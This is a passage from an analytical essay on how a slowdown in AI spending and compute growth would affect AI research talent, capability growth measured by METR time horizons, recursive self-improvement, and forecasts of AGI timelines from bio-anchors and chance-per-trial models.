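The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The National Academies noted that employers have long replaced some labour with software when skilled people were scarce. The AI assistants that now fill this role need a lot of computing power for every hour they work. A company that gives up rented chips to save money therefore loses research capacity the same day, whereas human staff could have kept working on the remaining chips. The assistants also compete with experiments for those chips.

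Research capacity could also recover faster after a downturn if AI models did the research. A laboratory can restart a stored model as soon as it has chips to run it on, whereas researchers who have moved into fields such as finance may not return, and training a new one takes about five years of doctoral study. If a bust made compute cheaper, a company with cash could also run these models for less. Whether such research could then sustain itself is a separate question.

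AI may take over the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, who learned from them. Fewer people would then gain the experience needed to choose research problems or notice when an automated result is wrong. This loss could go unnoticed for years, until the people who already have that experience start to retire.

### Data that could decide the matter

Departments could settle much of the argument about doctoral programmes by publishing how many students quit before finishing, in which year, and for what job. A rise in departures to AI laboratories, especially from the strongest groups, would support the claim that high pay is drawing students out of these programmes. If completion rates have held steady, the fall in new students better explains any future shortage, and research budgets and visas are more to blame than laboratories.

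After a bust, the most informative figure would be the rate at which people leave AI. Researchers could measure it with a small change to Carnegie's method, by checking the jobs of everyone who published at NeurIPS in 2025 each year and recording who had left AI and who had come back. The field would keep growing with far fewer recruits if 5% of its people left each year, but it would shrink if 20% did. Losing 20% a year would be much less worrying if many of those people later returned.

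To test how far compute has replaced people, a laboratory would have to ration its AI assistants while keeping its staff and experimental compute the same. It would learn more by doing this before a bust, which would cut all three at once and make their effects hard to separate. Giving some teams half their usual allowance of AI assistance for a few months would be enough for a first estimate, but a company competing with rivals has little reason to slow down its own researchers.

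## What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

A bust would leave AI laboratories with less new compute than they had planned, so their models would presumably improve more slowly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use two equations and a few assumptions to derive that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of capability. Some of those assumptions look weaker now than when the paper appeared.

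### From compute to time horizon

The paper measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long each task takes. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

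A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

Let Y be the time horizon and C the training compute. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. The first equation makes the horizon depend only on their product:

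Y = F(AC).

The second is a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when there are more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

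growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in E,

where growth means the logarithmic rate. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, they both grow at the same rate as the total. Putting everything together gives

growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute.

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. In the equation, compute is used both for larger training runs and for the experiments that improve algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with the equation only if γ stayed constant. If γ remains constant, the proportional rule follows.

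Research compute is all the compute a company uses for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### The test on two model families

Companies often train several sizes of model by the same method. Within such a family A is fixed, so plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with slope γ, and the lines for different families should be parallel. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups (measured by R²).

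The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the largest had little data for its size. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the amount an ideally balanced model would have needed, R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

This is fairly good evidence for the first equation, though it comes from only two model families. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. They don't consider the test decisive, and it can't support the second equation, because algorithms don't change within a family. The claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress is about as important to the result, but nobody has tested it this way.

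With a slope of 0.454 and an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, fivefold annual growth in compute should double time horizons about every six months, which is close to the actual doubling time of seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### Delays on OpenAI's spending path

To see what a slowdown might do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

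On this path of slower compute growth, AI systems can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach the same milestone seven years later than on the simple trend. The tasks they can complete at 80% reliability are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in task length has to happen after compute growth has slowed. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

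OpenAI's plans have since grown. The September report put its computing bill at $350 billion. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two totals cover different periods, and OpenAI may not spend the full $1.4 trillion, but a larger budget would postpone the slowdown and shorten the delays.

Faster progress would also shorten the delays. A model with a 16-hour horizon needs about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes 14 months at four months per doubling. If the best models had 16-hour horizons in mid-2026, they would reach one-month tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown began. The estimates of 2029 and 2033 are therefore out of date, but the rule behind them can still be applied to a new slowdown.

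### A spending freeze

Suppose that AI companies stop increasing their compute budgets. Compute then grows only as fast as price-performance, which has recently improved 1.49 times a year. If research compute had been growing fivefold a year, time horizons would double more slowly by a factor of

ln 5 / ln 1.49 = 1.609 / 0.399 ≈ 4.

The doubling time for time horizon would rise from four months to 16, or from seven months to 28. A tenfold increase, which takes just over a year with a four-month doubling time, would take about four and a half years with a 16-month one.

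The fivefold figure is the model's weakest input. It describes the largest training runs, but the model's input should be total research compute, for which good data are scarce. The world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. If research compute had grown at that rate, the freeze would be a smaller change and doubling times would only triple.

The basic model also leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on both experimental compute and human labour, giving labour about two thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If its staff keeps growing at that rate while compute growth halves, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is larger in a freeze, which cuts compute growth by much more than half. The next table applies their figures to a freeze.

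| Case | Slowdown | 4-month doubling becomes | 7-month doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth falls from 5× to 1.49× a year | 4.0× | 16 months | 28 months |
| Same, with the older rate of price-performance (1.33×) | 5.6× | 23 months | 40 months |
| Compute growth falls from 3.3× to 1.49× | 3.0× | 12 months | 21 months |
| 5× to 1.49×, while staff keep growing 1.6× | 2.9× | 12 months | 21 months |
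| 5× to 1.49×, and staff stop growing | 4.6× | 18 months | 32 months |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because a company that froze its compute budget would probably freeze hiring too.

All the rows are based on the assumptions that γ stays constant, that chips keep improving during the freeze, and that laboratories don't change how they divide their compute. A laboratory could reduce the effect of slower compute growth by moving compute from experiments to training. Raising the training share from 10% to 20% would lengthen time horizons by 37%, but a laboratory could double the share only a few times, and each doubling would leave less compute for finding better algorithms.

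The slowdown would also need some years to take full effect. If annual growth in chip purchases fell from 3.3-fold to 1.49-fold, the stock of chips would still double in the first year, assuming none wore out, then grow about 1.8-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A laboratory that rents its chips on a fixed budget would slow sooner.

Algorithmic progress would also slow with a lag. The paper ignores this lag because it lasts only months while compute is growing quickly, but it would last much longer in a freeze. With λ = 1, a value chosen only for illustration, algorithmic progress would fall to half its old rate after one year and about a third after three, and would eventually approach a quarter. Capability could therefore improve faster than expected for a year or two after budgets stopped growing.

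### Faster progress than the rule allows

The proportional rule comes from a period of steady growth, and time horizons have since grown faster. METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. Compute growth had not sped up to match, so at fivefold compute growth, a given increase in compute went with about 60% more doublings in time horizons than the seven-month trend implied.

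Some of the change comes from METR's switch to a newer set of tasks. On the previous set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

The time-horizon scale may also distort growth rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in ability can carry a model across the two-to-30-minute range and greatly lengthen its time horizon. GPT-5 was already well past that range in August 2025, so this effect can't explain rapid growth after that.

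Another possible cause of the speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Laboratories used little compute for this training at first, so they could increase it very quickly without increasing their total. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of that total. If reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, growth would have slowed back towards the seven-month trend anyway, and 28 months would be a better estimate for the freeze than 16.

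METR's study of Anthropic challenges the rule more directly, because benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, which under the rule would require faster growth in compute. But that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the earlier pace that METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. And METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, whereas the rule concerns all research compute.

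### What METR can still measure

Checking the rule after a freeze would require reliable time horizons, which are getting harder to obtain. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. However, the human completion times for the added tasks are estimates, since paying people to spend weeks on each one would be slow and expensive.

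The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually score. METR says that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. It also says its human times resemble those of a new hire or outside contractor, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. If Naam is right about how slowly AI has progressed on OpenAI's internal work, the baseline doubling time for real work is longer than either four or seven months, and a fourfold slowdown would lengthen it further.

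### Whether AI research could sustain itself

The basic model assumes that more researchers, human or artificial, can't speed up algorithmic progress unless experimental compute grows too. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The assumption is explicit in the paper, and of the model's assumptions it is the most likely to fail as AI takes over more research.

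A spending freeze might hardly matter to AI capability if AI speeds up AI research enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on that study. It is uncertain whether the acceleration compounds, because a one-time doubling of the pace would have produced much the same data so far.

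Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose co-authors include Whitfill, work out what compounding would require. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. Better models have to increase research effort, which has to improve algorithms, which have to produce better models again. The acceleration sustains itself if

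return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They take both to have been about threefold a year, which makes it 1. The third term is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. So research effort has to increase by at least

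1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

for each point that a model gains on the index.

The best available estimate is that each one-point gain in model capability raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and ln 4 / 16 is about 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but had been getting stronger.

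A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. On these numbers its strength is 6.5 × ln 4 / 16, or about 0.56. Every gain leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to another, and together they multiply the effect of the outside inputs by

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3.

This multiplier doesn't keep progress from slowing in a freeze. If the multiplier stays the same size and all the outside inputs grow a quarter as fast, capability also grows a quarter as fast. The proportional rule therefore still holds with a feedback loop of constant strength.

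If the loop strengthened so that the benefit rose from about 9% to 13.7% per point, still short of the threshold, the multiplier would eventually grow from 2.3 to about 9, enough to cancel a fourfold slowdown. This would take years because the effect builds up over many rounds of improvement. Whether a freeze slows AI much could therefore depend on a change of about five percentage points in a number that nobody has measured directly.

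The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. But correcting the overestimate of productivity would make a self-sustaining loop less likely, so the calculation can't reliably show whether AI research is now above or below the threshold.

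Several things could weaken the loop even after it crossed the threshold. AI might speed up only some parts of model training, for example by making existing code run faster, where the possible gains are limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then come in a spurt that ended when the parts AI hadn't sped up became the bottleneck. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at work that requires judgement. And testing new algorithms may require larger experiments, in which case a freeze would weaken the loop directly.

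### When the return on compute falls first

A spending freeze slows growth in an input while the methods still work. A technical plateau starts with the methods. Compute keeps growing, but each increase yields less, so γ falls or experiments stop producing useful ideas. The proportional rule can't predict this case because it assumes γ is constant.

A freeze and a plateau can look identical on a chart of time horizons. If γ fell to a quarter of its value while compute still grew fivefold a year, a four-month doubling time would become 16 months, just as in the freeze. Comparing models within a family should reveal the difference. The line relating their performance to compute would flatten at the top in a plateau, whereas a larger model would still beat a smaller one by the usual margin in a freeze.

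The largest Llama and Qwen models already show slight signs of such a bend. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute increased, the fit improved to an R² of 0.972. Under that fit, the delay for one-week tasks on OpenAI's spending path grew from two years to seven. So if returns are diminishing, the simple rule understates the delay from slower compute growth. But a small bend in two model families is weak evidence of diminishing returns, and METR's tracker had shown no sign that the exponential growth in time horizons was slowing.

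A plateau could also cause a bust. If γ and compute growth both fell to a quarter of their previous values, time horizons would grow at a sixteenth of their previous rate, and a four-month doubling time would become more than five years. A forecaster looking only at the chart would probably blame the methods for the whole slowdown, though spending would have caused half of it on a logarithmic scale.

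### Cheaper access to the same capability

Even if the best models stopped improving, existing levels of performance would keep getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using models that offered the best value at the time. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in a benchmark run by the lowest price any provider charged for them.

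The cost fell about fivefold a year on a set of graduate-level science questions and almost twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about fivefold, but it was based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval ran from an increase of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall.

Part of this fall in price came from cheaper chips and part from competition between providers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since these leave little room for high profit margins. They then removed the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year, and were left with an improvement of about threefold a year.

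In a freeze, algorithms would improve more slowly because researchers could run fewer additional experiments. If the proportional rule applies to this kind of efficiency too, the threefold improvement would fall to 3^(1/4), or about 1.3-fold. In a plateau with growing inputs, efficiency might keep improving at the old rate, since a laboratory that can't build a better model can still look for cheaper ways to run the one it has. The next table combines these figures with the 1.49-fold improvement in chips and leaves out changes in profit margins.

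| | Before | Spending freeze | Plateau with growing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | 1.3× | Up to 3× |
| Computing per dollar | 1.49× a year | 1.49× | 1.49× |
| Fall in the price of fixed performance | 4.5× a year | 2× | Up to 4.5× |
| Cost of a $100 task after three years | $1 | $13 | $1 or more |

The estimate for a freeze may be too pessimistic, because many efficiency gains come from training small models to imitate large ones, which needs less compute than finding a new method. But chips might improve more slowly in a long bust, which would keep the price higher.

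Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks grew between threefold and 18-fold a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the improvement among the best-value models was associated with higher spending per run. If customers froze their budgets too, they would forgo that half of the improvement even before any slowdown in training affected them. The model of Whitfill and colleagues omits this loss because it covers only the compute used to build AI systems.

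## Forecasting how long a plateau would last

Forecasters have two main ways of turning input trends into dates. In a threshold model, they estimate how much compute a goal requires and when a company could afford it. In a chance-per-trial model, they treat research as a series of attempts, each with the same small but unknown chance of success, and lower their estimate of that chance after every failure. Both were designed to forecast advanced AI. When applied to a plateau, each year of cheaper computing brings its end closer in a threshold model, while each year without success lengthens the expected wait in a chance-per-trial model.

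### Cotra's biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known threshold forecast. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knows this, so she used the human brain as a guide and considered six hypotheses, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises.

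| Hypothesis | What it takes as its guide | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from up to 17 minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, with 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
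| Long horizon | As for short, with 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a system better or worse, and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

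She then estimated what companies could afford. She assumed that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

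After 2025, growing budgets supply only about 38% of the growth in this model on a logarithmic scale, and almost none once spending reaches its cap. The forecast for later decades therefore depends heavily on computing getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that this is just one of many background assumptions, and that AGI (artificial general intelligence) now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. But a long plateau would remove that defence, because the price trend would then have to hold for decades.

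### A hundredfold rise in compute

Suppose that AI progress has stalled and will resume once the largest training run uses 100 times as much compute. If budgets first fall by a factor b (2 if they halve, 1 if they don't fall) and compute then grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

t = (ln 100 + ln b) / ln g.

| AI spending | Growth in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 5× a year | 2.9 years |
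| Stays flat | 1.49× a year | 11.5 years |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 1.49× a year | 13.3 years |
| Stays flat, with the older price trend | 1.33× a year | 16 years |
| Halves once, with the older price trend | 1.33× a year | 19 years |

Halving the budget adds only about two years, while the loss of budget growth adds almost nine.

The first row is probably optimistic. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from 5x a year to 2.5–3x, because companies won't want to keep lengthening their training runs. A 100x rise would then take four to five years. If Todd is right about bottlenecks in chip production, the same rise could take about ten years in the 2030s even during a boom, or nearly 18 if chip output stopped growing and only efficiency improved.

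A hundredfold is only an example, and Cotra's anchors show how uncertain the real figure is. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. It would already have passed the lifetime anchor, yet nothing like a second Industrial Revolution has followed. The next table shows how long it would take to get from that level to the three horizon anchors. It assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year if budgets grow, and only 1.3-fold a year in the other two cases, following the proportional rule for capability.

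| Anchor | Increase still needed | Spending keeps growing | Stays flat | Halves, then flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 820-fold | 2.5 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| Medium horizon | 250,000-fold | 5 years | 18 years | 19 years |
| Long horizon | 82 million-fold | 7 years | 27 years | 28 years |

Someone who knew exactly how spending and chip prices would develop could still be wrong by 17 years about when a stalled field would recover, simply by choosing the wrong anchor. The table may also be too optimistic for a technical plateau, since algorithms might have stopped improving. Reaching even the short-horizon anchor on a flat budget would then take about 17 years.

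### Why the 2020 forecast came out late

Two years after the draft report, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and thought training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had progressed faster than she expected.

The 2020 forecast was fairly accurate about chip prices and spending. Its largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. In a 2025 comparison used by Astral Codex Ten, John Crox checked the forecast's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms had improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%.

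Cotra based her estimate mainly on one image recognition paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

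Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 version of the model that allows AI to speed up its own development, and the expected date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right, but the correction shows how much a date can depend on one growth rate. The error didn't come from chip prices. After a bust, a forecaster could also be right that computing would keep getting cheaper and still be wrong by a decade about when AI progress would resume.

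### The chance-per-trial formula

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has heard only how much work and compute went into AI each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. This approach doesn't require an estimate of how much compute AGI needs. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

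He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year of research counts as one attempt, the 64 failures by 2020 give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

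Davidson therefore replaces the initial 1/2 with a much smaller first-trial probability, 1/m. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + m). To find the chance of no success in the next k trials, we multiply the chances of failure:

(n + m − 1)/(n + m) × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) × … × (n + m + k − 2)/(n + m + k − 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of no success = (n + m − 1) / (n + m + k − 1).

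For the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, with m = 300 and n = 64, the chance of no AGI is 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI, as in Davidson's table. The formula also gives his results for m = 100 (8.9%) and m = 1,000 (1.5%). It holds only for his preferred assumption about how quickly failures should change the estimate. If failures counted for twice as much, the 4.2% would fall to 3.6%.

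The choice of m makes a much bigger difference, and the evidence for it is poor. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually achieved, with a median time of 75 years, but the list leaves out goals that were never achieved. He also uses the rate at which mathematicians resolve notable conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year. This comparison has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant to AGI. He settles on about 1/300 a year, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and calls all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

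In this model, a plateau would barely change the chance of AGI. With m = 300, ten more years of failure after 2026 would lower the yearly chance only from 1/370 to 1/380. The model deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI has come to its goal, and there was a lot of that evidence by 2026. Its percentages are therefore probably far too low to use as forecasts now, but they are still useful for comparing what would happen in a boom and a bust.

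### What counts as a trial

As well as treating each calendar year as a trial, Davidson tries using each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The input-based estimates are higher because he expected both inputs to grow quickly, so each year would contain more trials.

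Treating each 1% increase in an input as a trial is natural if each doubling of the input brings a similar amount of progress. An input that grows F-fold goes through ln F / ln 1.01 trials. Davidson chooses the first-trial probability for research so that counting calendar years and counting research give the same answer for a typical field. He assumes that such a field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so it gets more trials and a higher chance of success. He estimates that one doubling of total research is equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

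With these conversions, the formula reproduces his main results for research and compute to within about a percentage point, so we can apply it to the same three spending cases. If budgets stay flat for ten years, compute grows 54-fold, which is about 400 trials. There have been about 4,830 since 1956, and m is about 6,330, so the chance of AGI in those ten years is

400 / (4,830 + 6,330 − 1 + 400) ≈ 3.5%.

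The table gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 if the number of researchers follows spending, and so keeps growing by 11% a year, stays flat or halves.

| What counts as a trial | Spending keeps growing | Stays flat | Halves, then flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1% more total research | 5.0% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 1% more compute | 13% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

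The choice of trial matters most in a boom, when counting trials by compute gives a chance about five times as high as counting them by calendar year. If spending stays flat, all three definitions give nearly the same chance. Their estimates of how much the freeze has lowered the chance differ much more. The reduction is zero if progress depends on time, about 30% if it depends on research, and nearly three quarters if it depends on compute.

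The 13% assumes ten more years of fivefold growth, which is hard to imagine. If growth slowed to 56% a year after three years, as Todd's bottlenecks imply, the figure would be about 7%. But cautious forecasts have underestimated growth before. Davidson's conservative scenario had the largest training run growing about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036, and Grok 4 had already reached about 1,700-fold by 2025.

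### Applying the formula to a plateau

To forecast the end of a plateau, we can restart the count when the plateau begins and define success as whatever ends it. Setting the chance of no success to one half gives the median remaining wait:

k = n + m − 1.

Each failed trial adds one trial to the median remaining wait. Suppose each trial is a year of research, and the first has a 10% chance of ending the plateau. The median wait is nine years at the start, but after five years without success, the median remaining wait is 14 years.

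The 10% is a defensible guess. 80,000 Hours writes that researchers have recently found a new driver of progress, such as reasoning models, every year or two, while more fundamental advances such as deep learning have come about once a decade. A plateau would probably be too short to cause much of a bust unless ending it required a fundamental advance.

The chance could also depend on how quickly the inputs grow. Suppose the 10% applies to a year in which compute grows fivefold and total research grows by 11%. If they grow more slowly, a calendar year counts as less than one full trial, so the median plateau gets longer.

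| What progress depends on | Spending keeps growing | Stays flat | Halves, then flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 years | 9 years | 9 years |
| Research | 9 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| Compute | 9 years | 36 years | 38 years |

Halving the field's resources would delay progress far more if progress depends on research than if it depends on compute. Half as many researchers do half as much work every year, whereas cheaper chips make up for a halved compute budget in less than two years. So even if chips kept improving at the old rate, a bust could greatly prolong a plateau by driving researchers out of the field.

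One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's model, objected that the idea of a "first trial" of AGI is meaningless, let alone its probability. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic but argues that his results don't depend much on them. He also tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, adjusted to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research. With 100 required achievements, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, a small change compared with the effect of choosing a different m. The objection is stronger for a plateau, because there is no record of past plateaus to use in choosing m.

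### Why cheaper inputs don't fix a date

If computing kept getting cheaper through a bust, a later recovery would be more likely, but its date would still depend on what had caused the plateau. Sometimes the ideas already exist and only the compute is missing. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind deep learning decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. A plateau caused by a lack of compute would end roughly on the schedule of a threshold model.

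Ending the plateau could also require a new idea, which cheaper chips wouldn't supply. Current systems are poor at learning from small amounts of data and don't keep learning from experience as people do. 80,000 Hours reports the argument that AI won't be able to do most jobs until someone solves both problems, perhaps through a bigger breakthrough. It also mentions that AI may need years of real-world data to learn some important tasks. Companies would have to deploy AI widely to collect that data, and they would deploy it less in a bust.

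To estimate how much cheaper chips would help end a plateau, suppose that spending stays flat and that ending the plateau is equally likely to require a hundredfold rise in compute or a new idea. Suppose also that the idea has a 10% chance of arriving in the first year, regardless of compute growth.

| Years since the plateau began | Chance it has ended, if chips improve 49% a year | Chance it has ended, if chips stop improving |
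|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 24% |
| 12 | 79% | 29% |

Cheaper chips make no difference after eight years but an enormous difference after 12. The jump between the two rows depends on knowing that the threshold is a hundredfold. If the threshold could be anywhere from tenfold to ten-thousandfold, compute alone could take from six to 23 years to reach it, and the chance of having reached it would rise gradually over that period.

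The two AI winters, of about six years each, don't narrow this range much. Even if winters had a constant chance of ending each year, two examples would be consistent with an average length of anywhere from 2.5 to 34 years (a 90% confidence interval). The winters were also periods of low funding, which needn't last as long as a technical plateau.

Existing chips won't preserve the boom's computing power through a long plateau either, because they wear out. Suppose that chips last five years, a figure chosen for illustration, and that a severe bust cuts AI spending by 90%. If the stock of computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year before the bust, purchases in the final year of the boom made up about 70% of it. Five years later, only the chips bought during the bust would remain. They would provide about 1.3 times the original computing power if the amount a dollar buys kept growing by 49%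 a year, but only about a third of it if that amount stayed the same. Whether researchers had more compute or much less when a new idea arrived could therefore depend on whether chips kept getting cheaper.

### By 2030, or more slowly

The claim that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer follows from the idea that progress depends on how fast inputs grow. 80,000 Hours argues that AGI isn't equally likely in every five-year period, because a breakthrough is most likely while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. In Davidson's compute-based model, fivefold annual growth in compute gives about 160 trials a year, while 56% growth gives only about 45. If bottlenecks slowed growth that much, the yearly chance of AGI would fall by around 70%.

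But the article's own probabilities are less dramatic than its claim. It gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a path that takes decades. If the fast scenario fails, these figures still leave an even chance of transformative AI before 2036. (Todd says that the percentages can move by 25 points from one day to the next.)

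Forecasts that run past 2030 don't have a sharp break at that year either. In Cotra's 2022 revision, the yearly chance of transformative AI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, declines gently from about 4.4% between 2030 and 2036 to 3.4% between 2036 and 2050. Later evidence would presumably change both figures.

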